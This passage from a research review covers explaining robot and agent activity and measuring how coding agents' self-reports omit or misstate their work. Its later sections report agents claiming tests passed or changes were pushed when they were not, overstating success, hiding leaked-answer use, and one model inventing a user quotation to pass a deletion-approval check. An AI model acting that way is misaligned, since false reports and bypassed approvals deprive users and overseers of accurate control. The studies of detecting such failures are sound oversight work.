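These methods belong to a broader approach called model reconciliation, in which an explanation changes the user's model until the robot's plan makes sense in it. In the original version, the program starts with the user's model and adds enough facts to make the plan the best one in that model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested this version with a mock search-and-rescue task in which rubble had made the human commander's map out of date.

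In their first study, participants played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. The 12 people asked only to show that each route was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference between the maps. The 10 also asked to use as little information as possible mostly marked the smallest sufficient set. So people can produce minimal explanations, but don't seem to unless communication is limited. Some also left out facts that the commander could work out after seeing the robot succeed. For example, if the robot has already driven down a corridor, the commander doesn't need to be told that it was clear. This suggests that a report after a run can sometimes be shorter than a proposal before it.

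In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route on each of 12 maps was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations were right in the great majority of cases, but the study had no comparison group without access to them, so it can't show how much the explanations helped.

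A robot can also avoid the need to explain by doing what people expect, but in this study that made its routes much less efficient. On average, the robot's best routes had a plan cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 map changes to explain. Routes that already looked best on the commander's map needed no explanation but had a plan cost of 16. Participants still asked for an explanation of these routes about a third of the time.

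Some evidence suggests that removing facts makes an explanation easier to use. In the 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues had 28 students play a puzzle game without being told its rules. Whenever a student tried an impossible move, one group saw the full state and rules, while the other saw only the facts behind that failure and any earlier failures. The group that saw fewer facts finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the other group, and reported a lower workload (8.4 against 10.1 on a 20-point scale). With 14 students in each group and no significance test reported, this result is only suggestive. The students were also learning a game, not checking what a robot did.

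The same three researchers ran a larger study for a 2025 paper, *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*. They recruited 180 people and split them into six groups of 30. Each group got a different version of an explanation of why a trip couldn't take less than an hour. The full version described the whole planning model in 4,596 characters. The simplest version, at 1,493 characters, left out many facts, ignored chance events, covered the trip only as far as the airport terminal, and dropped actions that couldn't help the traveler get there. Participants then had to work out how to speed up the trip.

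| | Simplest version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Finished in time and passed a check question | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Of those, answered correctly | 22 (81%) | 18 (86%) |
| Average time for a correct answer | 238 s | 394 s |
| Satisfied with the explanation | 85% | 90% |

Sreedharan and colleagues count 22 correct answers against 18 as an advantage for the simplest version, but among the people who remained after the check, the full version did slightly better. The simplest version's clear benefit was speed, and it may also have reduced dropout. Length wasn't all that slowed readers. They took 370 seconds with a 2,274-character version that kept the irrelevant actions, but only 300 seconds with a 3,211-character version that kept the extra facts. This gives display designers a reason to remove irrelevant actions before shortening the descriptions of relevant ones.

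The satisfaction scores are a reason not to choose a level of detail by asking people which one they like. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 participants compared pairs of explanations and preferred those with ample information. By contrast, in a study for the 2019 paper on impossible tasks, 37 of 39 people chose an explanation built around one unreachable subgoal over a list of three failed plans, though 17 of those 37 also wanted an example of a failed plan. Neither study measured whether the preferred explanation helped people understand more.

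### Where the assumptions fail

All of the methods above assume that the planner's model is correct and change only the user's. In the folder run, the agent deleted `survey (1).csv` because it wrongly believed the file was a duplicate. Suppose the user asks why it didn't keep both files. In the agent's model, that alternative fails because the folder would still contain a duplicate. The search would work as intended and return "`survey (1).csv` is a duplicate" as the missing fact, so the user would receive the agent's mistake as an explanation.

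*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that lets users respond to an explanation by correcting the robot's records. When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model matches the words in the question to those records. The system checks whether the records include that kind of object, whether the action is in fact available, whether the robot has located the object and whether a precondition is blocking the action. It gives the first mismatch it finds as the explanation. If the robot can't open a drawer because its records list the drawer as already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system updates the record. If the robot hasn't detected an object, the system first checks the camera image and may suggest moving the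 wheelchair for a better view.

This removes the need to write out the user's model in advance and lets the user dispute the robot's belief, but it still requires a planning model of the robot. The language model interprets the question and phrases the answer, while the preconditions come from a separate action model that people wrote. A coding or office agent usually has no such model. Its tools have descriptions, but its log doesn't list the conditions under which it would delete a file. A developer could ask a language model to infer these conditions, but the guarantees would then apply to the inferred model, which may differ from whatever led the agent to act.

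Fitting explanations too closely to the user is also risky. In their survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) point out that a system may produce false explanations if it learns which ones satisfy users without checking them against the planner's model.

The user's model may also be wrong rather than just incomplete. For example, the technician might believe that the robot charges itself while driving. The 2021 paper shows that the method can still refute a foil in this case if it treats every fact as one the user may have misunderstood. Once the user has correct information about the facts in the explanation, the foil fails whatever else they believe. The explanation is longer, however, because it has to cover every use of those facts, including uses the user already understood. The guarantee also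 doesn't hold if the user knows something that the robot's model cannot represent. If the technician suggested another route because a corridor had just flooded, the robot might need to learn about the flood from the technician.

The last assumption is that the user asks a precise question. Most people would ask "Why did you go to the dock?" without giving an alternative plan. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) covers such questions for agents programmed with explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card on the way to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including the absence of a colleague whose office has better coffee. If the user adds "instead of borrowing someone else's", only two parts remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. When the user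 gives no alternative, the program keeps every part of the answer that is relevant to at least one alternative available at that point, so vague questions get longer answers.

Winikoff's study with human participants gave some evidence that people preferred the shorter, contrastive answers and trusted the system more after reading them. But it showed no clear benefit from giving explanations at all, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

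Even a vague question requires the user to notice something unexpected. The technician could see that the parcel was late, but the owner of the shared folder, reading "Removed duplicates", has no reason to ask about call 26. A method that only answers questions would therefore never explain that call.

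## How robots describe their activity at several levels of detail

A user who doesn't know what to ask depends on the description an agent gives unprompted, and someone has to choose how detailed it is. Roboticists faced this choice with CoBot, a service robot that carries objects and escorts visitors around connected buildings at Carnegie Mellon University. A researcher may want to know every turn CoBot took, while an office worker may only want to know why it was late. *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) presents an algorithm that can describe the same trip in 36 ways.

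### Three separate settings

The 36 versions come from three settings, which together make up what they call the verbalization space:

- **Abstraction** is the choice of vocabulary. From most concrete to most abstract, the four options are map coordinates; distances, angles and times; straight stretches and turns; and landmarks such as corridors and kitchens.
- **Specificity** is the number of pieces in the description. It can treat the trip as a whole, floor by floor, or stretch by stretch.
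- **Locality** is the part of the trip it covers: all of it, one building or floor, or the area around one landmark.

On one trip, CoBot went from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. The table describes the trip at five settings. The fourth description is the algorithm's output, and the others follow its rules in simplified wording.

| Abstraction | Locality | Specificity | Description |
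|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | Whole trip | Every stretch | From office 3201 I took the 3200 corridor, rode up to the seventh floor, crossed the bridge, passed the kitchen and followed the 7400 corridor to office 7416. |
| Landmarks | Whole trip | One piece | I went from office 3201 to office 7416. |
| Landmarks | Near the kitchen | Every stretch | I came off the bridge, passed the kitchen and entered the 7400 corridor. |
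| Distances and times | Seventh floor | One piece | I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor. |
| Turns | Seventh floor | Every stretch | I went straight, turned left, went straight and turned right. |

These descriptions can't be ranked from least to most detailed. The first is the longest, but only the fourth gives the distance the robot drove, and only the fifth includes its turns.

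The program labels the points on the route in the chosen vocabulary and discards those outside the requested area. It then divides the rest into segments, fills in a sentence template for each one and joins the sentences with "then". Rosenthal and colleagues ran it on 24 random routes at all 36 settings. Descriptions that covered the route stretch by stretch averaged 55 to 104 words, and those that covered it in one piece averaged 10 to 18. Among the shorter descriptions, those using landmarks were longer than those using turns or distances, so a more abstract vocabulary doesn't always shorten the text. The test showed that the text varied as intended, but it didn't show whether people understood the trips better.

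The same settings help explain why "Removed duplicates" is a false description of the folder run. The description is coarse, but it is false because it uses the vocabulary of the agent's purpose. "Deleted two files and renamed two" also covers the 13 calls in one line, but it uses the vocabulary of file operations and is true. A user worried about the survey might prefer to keep that vocabulary and narrow the locality to `survey (1).csv`. A single "more detail" button doesn't let the user choose which setting to change.

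### Asking for a different level

Perera, working with the same three researchers, let people change the settings by talking to the robot. The researchers asked 100 people online to imagine that CoBot had just arrived at their office, to find out how people phrase such requests. Each person wrote 12 requests for a particular kind of description. After each one, they saw an example of the result and wrote another request for the opposite kind, such as a briefer version of a thorough account. This gave 2,400 requests, each labeled with the kind of description the survey instructions had specified.

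The researchers trained simple text classifiers to assign each request one of six labels, high or low on each of the three settings. The best classifier used the words in the request and was right 73% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. In a conversation, each new request adjusts one setting. A user can ask for an exact account of the trip, then for only the part near an open area, then for the same part in terms of what the robot computed. The robot answers the last request with coordinates.

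A live test with seven people went less well. They made 84 requests, and the classifier chose the intended label for 46 of them (55%). Participants said the new description fully matched what they wanted in 40 cases, almost matched in 12 and didn't match in 32.

Some of the errors came from the participants. One, instructed to ask for a shorter description, wrote "Tell me about your whole path." The classifier took this as a request to cover more of the route, the robot did so, and the participant was satisfied. A current language model would almost certainly interpret the wording better than these classifiers did, but it would still have to guess when a request is ambiguous. "Tell me more" could mean more steps, more technical language or a longer stretch of the run. Separate controls, such as "show exact commands" and "show only this file", would remove the need to guess.

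### Moving up to a purpose or down to a method

CoBot's most abstract vocabulary has words for places but not for reasons. *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017) illustrates the difference with a robot that describes its trip by saying it arrived via Fifth Avenue, and explains the trip by adding that this was the shortest route.

Hierarchical task networks store some of the reasons for a robot's actions in the plan. A designer lists large tasks and writes one or more methods for dividing each into smaller ones, down to actions the robot can carry out directly. The planner chooses among the methods, and the finished plan can record which task each action serves.

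Bercher and colleagues used this kind of planning in an assistant that helps people connect the parts of a home theatre. A simplified plan for such a job might look like this:

```
Get picture and sound from the player to the television
├── Connect the player to the amplifier
│   ├── Plug cable A into the player
│   └── Plug cable A into the amplifier
└── Connect the amplifier to the television
    ├── Plug cable B into the amplifier
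    └── Plug cable B into the television
```

If the user asks why cable A has to go into the amplifier, the program can move up one level and answer that this connects the player to the amplifier. If the user asks why again, it can give the purpose of the whole job. A user who doesn't know how to connect the player can move down to the instructions for the two plugs. If the player and the amplifier also had separate sockets for picture and sound, the designer could add a second method for connecting them, and the answer to "how" would depend on which method the planner had chosen.

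A program can also explain an action by what it makes possible later. Chakraborti and colleagues describe explanations that follow a chain from an action to the goal, naming the preconditions that the action supplies for later actions. The method also works for the larger tasks in a hierarchy, which allows a shorter chain. For example, a program can explain, without mentioning a plug, that the player has to be connected to the amplifier because otherwise the amplifier would have nothing to pass on to the television.

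Each level in such a plan has a definite meaning because a person defined it, but someone has to do that work again for each new kind of job. CoBot had a similar problem with its map. Selvaraj points out that labelling landmarks by hand isn't practical for every new building, and automated one kind of label by training a neural network to recognize from a camera image which floor the robot had reached by elevator.

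### Layered summaries from sensor data

Language models later took over much more of this work. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, used one to explain why a household robot had failed at a task. The system starts with color and depth images, sound and the robot's own state, and converts them into three layers:

1. The sensory layer records the relevant objects, their condition and their positions in each frame, along with any recognized sounds.
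2. The event layer keeps only key frames, such as those where the scene changes, a sound starts or stops, or a subgoal ends, and writes a caption for each.
3. The subgoal layer keeps the observations made at the end of each subgoal.

The language model first checks in the subgoal layer whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If the robot missed one, the program retrieves the events up to that point and prompts the model for the cause. In one example, the robot couldn't put a pot on the stove at 00:44 because it had dropped the pot at 00:36. If the robot achieved every subgoal but still failed the task, the model looks for a mistake in the plan.

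Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated failures, using GPT-4 and assuming perfect object recognition. Human judges rated these shares of the explanations as correct and informative:

| Method | Failures in carrying out the plan | Failures in the plan itself |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals first, then events | 88.4% | 84.2% |
| Subgoal layer only | 76.7% | 71.9% |
| Summary without the step-by-step search | 46.5% | 61.4% |

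The models are old, but the pattern is still informative. The coarse layer was enough to explain most failures. Adding the events helped, and the order in which the model read them mattered even more. However, every run in the test was a known failure. In the folder run, a check of the subgoal "remove duplicates" at the end of step 3 would find no duplicates left and pass, so the search would never reach call 26.

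A simpler design offers a few fixed modes. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a narration system with an alert mode for information that needs the user's attention, an info mode that summarizes without numbers or part names, and a debug mode that includes everything. Three modes are easier to choose between than 36 settings, but each one fixes the vocabulary, the length and what is included, so a user can't get exact numbers for one event without getting them for all the others.

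### Searching months of robot history

For longer histories, *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) describes a tree called H-EMV. Its lowest layers hold raw recordings and descriptions of each scene, and the layers above them hold events and then goals. Above the goals, a language model groups and summarizes entries level by level, as in STAIR, until one entry covers the whole history. To answer a question, another model starts with the tree collapsed and opens the branches that seem relevant. This model can also examine the stored images if the text doesn't contain the answer.

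With the upper summaries, the system processed much less text during this search. On simulated household histories of 100 episodes, spanning nearly two months, the system without them processed 249,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads) per question and answered 21% correctly. With them, it processed 5,600 tokens per question and answered 25% correctly. A worked example in the prompt raised the score to 34%, which was still too low for users to rely on the answers.

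In tests on ARMAR-7, a humanoid robot, failure to find the right branch of the tree contributed to 19 of 20 answers that were wrong or only partly right. Faults in building the tree contributed to seven. Some summaries, such as "performed various actions", were too broad to guide a search. A person searching the same tree would have no more reason than the model to look under that label.

The successor, H²-EMV, builds the tree while the robot works and deletes old details (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, *Learning to Forget*, 2026). Each entry has a default lifetime, such as 15 minutes for raw observations and a day for goals. When an entry expires, a language model decides whether to keep it, using written rules about what the user considers important. If a user asks about something the system has deleted, their feedback changes the rules. The deleted entry leaves a placeholder for its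 time span, so the gap remains visible.

In tests that included 20.5 hours of ARMAR-7 recordings, this reduced memory size by 45% and the computation needed to answer questions by 35%. After feedback, accuracy rose by 70% from the first round of questions to the second, but in the first round, versions with forgetting scored roughly half as well as the equivalent version without it. Learning from feedback therefore does little for the first person who needs a detail nobody has flagged as important, like the colleague looking for the sixty missing responses.

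*Industrial ReMEmbR* (Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues, 2026) presents another system, which writes a description only when a question arrives. It builds on an earlier robot memory that wrote a caption for every three-second clip. A caption such as "A forklift in a warehouse" may be accurate but omit that the forklift is blocking the aisle, and then the memory can't be used to answer a question about blocked aisles. The newer system stores a compressed form of each clip and describes it with the question in view, so it can describe the same clip again for a different question. In 450 tests, descriptions generated from the stored data were identical to those the original model produced from the clip. Each clip takes up about 550 kilobytes.

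Some evidence suggests that people benefit from summaries written for their question. Katuwandeniya, Tian and Kulić (2024), in *What did the Robot do in my Absence?*, had 30 people answer questions about 40-minute videos from search-and-rescue robots. One group received general summaries, and the other could type queries to get summaries based on them. Both groups also did one task with only the raw video. People answered significantly more accurately with query-based summaries than with general summaries or raw video, but they took longer. Storyboards of still images worked better than short videos or text, especially for questions about objects. Text was at a disadvantage because a model wrote the general version from a summary video that had already dropped about 85% of the footage. Participants also had a list of questions, so they knew what to search for.

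### Levels that a software agent lacks

ARMAR-7's software records which action the robot is carrying out and which larger action called it, so H-EMV can take its event and goal layers directly from the robot's control system. A model groups the material only for the layers above them. When the simulated version had to infer actions and objects from video alone, its score on the 100-episode histories fell from 34% to 15%.

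A coding or office agent falls between these two cases. Its action log records exactly what it did, so nobody has to infer a deletion from a picture. But the log usually has no goal layer, and a model has to infer the steps afterwards, which leaves their boundaries and labels uncertain. The agent's task list is a poor substitute because agents often abandon planned steps. A developer could require the agent to name the current step with every call, much as Vispute and Kadam propose that it state its intent. The harness would then record which calls belong to each step during the run, although the agent would still choose the names.

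Descriptions written on demand are easier to carry over to AI agents. An action log is mostly text and takes far less space than video, so a company can keep all of it and have a model write a new description for each question. Someone who asks whether the agent read each file in full before deleting it can get the right answer from calls 18 to 26. The five-step summary doesn't contain that answer, and neither would a longer rewording of it.

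## What agents' own summaries omit and misstate

Descriptions written on demand help only the users who ask for them. Most users read only the agent's self-report, and the agent chooses what to include in it. In 2026, several research groups compared such reports with the underlying records, but only for coding agents.

### How much of the log a report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took their sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat, which contains 355,942 tool calls. Their main measure was omission, the share of executed actions to which no claim in the report refers. A language model split each report into claims. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one logged action, using file names and commands where possible and a model's judgment elsewhere. If the log has *N* actions and the claims match *M* of them,

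omission = 1 − *M*/*N*.

Suppose the agent ends the folder run with "I sorted nine files into subfolders, removed two duplicates, updated the report and emailed it." That makes four claims about 40 calls, so omission is 1 − 4/40 = 0.90. Mean omission in the study was similar, at 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, so reports mentioned 9.4% of actions on average.

This score makes the omission sound worse than it is, because each claim can count for only one action. The four claims in the folder report refer to nine moves, two deletions, two edits and an email. Counting all 14 would lower the omission score to 0.65, and the remaining 26 calls are 22 reads and four renames. At the study's medians of four claims and 59 actions, a report can't score below 0.93 however well the agent writes it. The median score was 0.949. The measure therefore mostly reflects the number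 of claims relative to the length of the run, and choosing better claims would hardly change it.

The omission score also weights every action equally. If the agent replaced "removed two duplicates" with "read the meeting notes", the score would still be 0.90, although the report would no longer mention either deletion. Even if claims could match several actions and the score covered only the 18 calls that changed something, this replacement would raise it only from 0.22 to 0.33. A separate omission score for deletions would rise from 0 to 1.

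Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, or how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. A model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. The researchers compared these lists with the logs and got a mean F1 score of 0.202. F1 also depends on how many guesses are wrong, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that the model recovered about a fifth of the log, as they describe it. A reader who made no wrong guesses would score 0.20 after recovering only a ninth of the actions. The model was also told not to list actions just because a competent agent would probably have taken them, so a developer who knows that agents usually read a file before editing it could do better.

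Neither score helped much to identify sessions that had gone wrong. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, and recoverability was unrelated to how closely the agent had followed its plan. Incomplete reports are normal, so finding one gives the user little reason to investigate.

### Reports that resemble the plan

When an agent departs from its plan, the report may still follow the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested for this with a repair index, which compares the sequence of action types in the report (*R*) with those in the plan (*P*) and the log (*L*):

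repair = LCS(*R*, *P*)/|*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*)/|*R*|

Here LCS is the length of the longest sequence of actions that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |*R*| is the number of actions in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported actions are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

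The median repair across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair rose as execution departed from the plan (rank correlation 0.55), and in the sessions with the greatest departures, reports tended to be closer to the abandoned plan.

Some of this rise follows from the definitions. Repair can be positive only when the agent has departed from its plan, because if it carried out the whole plan in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan must also be in the log. The researchers controlled for the lengths of all three sequences, but this made little difference and doesn't remove the effect. Comparing each plan and log with a report from another session would help show how much of the pattern would arise anyway. Even so, a report that matches the plan is weak evidence that the agent followed it.

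### Separating compression from errors

A single omission score can't distinguish a good short report from a dangerous one, and it doesn't cover false claims. At least four things can happen when an agent condenses its log:

| What happens | Example from the folder run | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless compression | "Sorted nine files into subfolders" | Nine moves |
| Important omission | "Tidied the folder and emailed the report" | Two deletions that the report leaves out |
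| False action claim | "Compared both survey files in full" | Two reads that stopped at line 20 |
| Outcome claimed without a check | "Both deleted files were duplicates" | No full comparison of the survey files |

Checking each claim in an agent's summary against the log can expose false claims about what the agent did, but it misses important omissions because there is no claim to check. To find those, someone has to start from the log and decide which actions the user needed to know about. When the agent claims an outcome it hasn't checked, the log shows only that it had too little evidence, and the claim may still be true.

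### Important omissions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured omission by content instead of counting actions. They had agents work on 37 coding tasks and extracted facts from the records, including failures, risks and decisions. They turned these facts into 4,799 questions and had a model answer the same questions from different material:

| Material | Score |
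|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could supply most of the missing information but hadn't volunteered it. In one task involving Django, a web framework, the agent had identified a risk that, in certain setups, a user's other device could get a server error instead of a normal logout after a password change. The reports didn't convey this, so a supervisor would have had no reason to ask.

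The questions came from the record, so many concern details a user might never need. But the gap was nearly as large (55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record) for 125 questions that two models both judged relevant to supervising the work. Repeating this with people judging relevance would be useful.

The biggest problem was too little detail about things the report mentioned. Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to this, and 42% and 34% to facts the report left out entirely. Adding a bare mention of a fact made no detectable difference to the score, but adding evidence as well raised it by about 19 points. The summary "Removed two duplicates" has the same weakness. It counts as coverage in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measure because it mentions the deletions, but it doesn't identify the files or show how much of them the agent compared.

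Some of these problems can be fixed without making the reports longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote them at the same length, the score rose by about eight points.

### False claims and unchecked outcomes

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often the log failed to support a claim. Their model put the figure at 35.3%, but it did badly when checked against hand coding. They coded 99 claims that simple matching couldn't settle, without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with the model on 56% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.185). The model found support for 67% of the claims, compared with 36% for the hand coding.

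The researchers treat 35.3% as a likely underestimate and draw no conclusions from it. The hand-coded rate can't replace it, because the 99 claims behind that rate were harder to match than most and weren't a simple random sample. The model's tendency to credit too many claims is less of a problem for the omission score, since it can only make reports look more complete.

The hand-coded cases are more informative than the rate. One agent claimed an outcome it had not checked, reporting "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any tests. Two other agents claimed actions they had not taken. One said it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but its log ended with commands that only display changes. The other reported creating a pull request, a proposed change for others to review, when it had only inspected an automated test run and read some configuration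 files.

Agents may also run a real check that doesn't establish what they claim. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, give several examples:

- An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request hadn't changed.
- An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it should start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt.
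- An agent filtered the output of a code checker down to a line stating how many files it had checked, then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error.

A display that linked "Done" to the 225 passing tests would make this report more convincing without making it true.

Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports by hand and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't establish, and 100 of those contained more than one. To see which kinds of error were common, they examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the work and only 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken. The true share of misreported actions may be higher, since users are more likely to notice a broken feature than a comparison the agent falsely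 claimed to have made.

They also had more success with automated checking. Their detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of common error types, found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. These scores imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 test claims were unfaithful, well below Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's 35.3%, even though both studies used SWE-chat. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because nobody had tested it.

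*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger collection of 20,574 sessions, about 28% of them from SWE-chat. Of 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, mostly premature claims of success. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents' reports are wrong, because it is a share of these episodes only and excludes errors that developers didn't notice or mention.

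Reporting problems made up a growing share of these episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes fell. The increase in share wasn't significant within either code editors or command-line tools alone. Reporting problems were a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions (27%) than in code editors (20%), and command-line sessions came mostly later in the period, so the change may partly reflect which tools people were using.

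### Whether newer models report more accurately

Tests published in AI companies' system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, suggest that newer models report their work more honestly. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 gives a dishonesty rate of 4.6% for code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than earlier models to leave flaws in code unreported.

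OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests. One counted misleading statements in final messages about coding work, such as false reports of completed actions or checks. The other gave the model a task that needed a search tool, made the tool unavailable and recorded whether the final message acknowledged this. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed four times as often as Astra on the coding test and ten times as often on the search test. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports and ran both tests without the instructions it normally gives models to prevent them, so the results don't measure how often users will encounter the problem.

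The record for real use is more mixed. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the June card, Anthropic found in 886 internal sessions that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false claims of completed tasks than with earlier models. But the model still sometimes used leaked answers in coding tests without telling the user, about as often as most of its predecessors.

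Better reports can also make the remaining errors harder to spot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tentatively describes tests of a newer Claude model on tasks that offered a chance to cheat. An automated grader flagged some runs, but the model's explanations were so plausible that peralice first suspected the grader was faulty. On closer inspection, the numbers the model claimed to have used differed from those in its code.

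### Summaries of the agent's reasoning

Some interfaces also show the agent's reasoning, which could fill gaps in the report, but users often see only a summary of it, as in Codex. Only 670 of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied included recorded reasoning, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that it had already been summarized. A summary of that length might read "Files match, so deleting the extra copy." If the full reasoning was that the first 20 lines matched and the rest probably did too, the summary would omit the detail that might have alerted the user.

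Hidden reasoning can't explain everything missing from reports. In Xu and colleagues' test, access to the terminal display alone raised the score by about 21.5 points. The full record added another 19.1 points, but it contained other material besides reasoning. Neither study compared summarized reasoning with the original, so it remains unclear how much is lost in summarizing.

The original reasoning may be incomplete too, and a summary can't supply what the model never wrote down. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's written reasoning was a good guide to what it did next. But OpenAI found that Astra had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. Anthropic likewise found that Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning more reliably than most earlier Claude models.

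### Inaccuracy and intent

A false report doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone. In the folder run, the agent believed its false claim that it had "removed two duplicates". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the agents in their unsupported cases may also have believed what they reported. In nearly half of the reporting problems that Tang and colleagues found, the cause wasn't clear from the conversation. They suggest that training may reward finished work more than honest reporting because finished work is easier to measure. That could lead agents to overstate their work without intending to mislead.

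OpenAI calls its coding test "Coding Deception", but honest mistakes could produce some of the same misleading statements. Showing intent requires other evidence, such as the model's reasoning, its internal activity or the circumstances. Anthropic reports finding signs of "knowing fabrication" in Mythos 5.1's internal activity.

It also describes a case from its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. The model tried to delete a job to free computing power for an experiment, which required the user's explicit approval. It passed the check by supplying a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that they served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own.

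The cause of a false report affects which safeguards will work. Asking the agent to recheck its work could correct the mistake in the folder run, because reading past line 20 would show that the files were different. Rechecking would be a poor safeguard against an invented quotation, which the system can catch only by comparing it with what the user wrote.

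## Linking each statement in a summary to the recorded actions

A user can check an agent's quotation by comparing it with what the user wrote. Provenance links in a display can extend this check to a whole self-report by connecting each statement to the recorded actions and sources behind it. A user who doubts the statement "removed two duplicates" can then open the relevant entries without searching through 40 calls.

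### From a sentence to its log entries

To add the links, a program splits the summary into claims, searches the log for entries that support each claim, attaches those entries, and marks any claim that has no support. It has to separate all the claims within a sentence. For example, "Removed two duplicates" contains the claims that the agent deleted two files and that both were duplicates. If the program treats these as one claim, it will link the sentence to two real deletions, and the sentence will look fully supported even if nothing in the log shows that the files were duplicates.

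The method that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to measure omission could also link claims to log entries. Fixed rules settled 45% of claims and a language model 53%. The rules pick the first log entry that contains the file or command named in the claim, which isn't always the right one. In the folder run, the agent moved `survey (1).csv` before deleting it, so a claim about the deletion could be linked to the move. A display would need to match the type of action as well.

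The evidence for a claim that the agent did *not* do something is the absence of any matching entry in the log. This evidence is only as reliable as the log is complete. For example, a script that changes a whole folder may not list every file it changes, so the log can lack an entry for a file that was changed.

Suppose the agent reports, "I sorted nine files and removed two duplicates. I deleted nothing else." The links could look like this:

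| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted nine files | Calls 9–17, nine moves | Supported |
| Deleted two files | Calls 20 and 26 | Supported |
| `budget (1).xlsx` was a duplicate | Calls 18 and 19, both files read in full | Supported |
| `survey (1).csv` was a duplicate | Calls 24 and 25, lines 1–20 only | Not established |
| Deleted nothing else | No other deletion in 40 calls | Supported |

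The line numbers in the fourth row help the reader most in checking the summary. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing this kind of detail with every claim: the evidence, the exact value taken from it, and the result of the check. In the paper's example, an agent claims a gain of 4.2 percentage points in accuracy, but its experiment log records a smaller improvement or none. A link to the exact value lets the reader compare the two numbers without searching the whole log.

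### Links added afterwards and links written with the answer

Links also differ in origin, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes three kinds. The software running the agent can record some links directly, such as which call produced which file. A person or model can infer others after the run. The agent can also declare links, as when it cites a source, and the survey rates these links weakest. The software can record that call 26 deleted a file, but someone has to judge whether calls 24 and 25 justified the deletion.

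A link that the agent writes along with its answer is still a declared link, but a program can check it. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attach a record to every sentence, giving the tool call, the supporting evidence and how the sentence relates to that evidence (quotation, compression or inference). They checked the record's format, whether the cited call exists, whether the evidence is authentic and whether it supports the sentence in the way stated. During training, an answer with even one failed link earned no reward.

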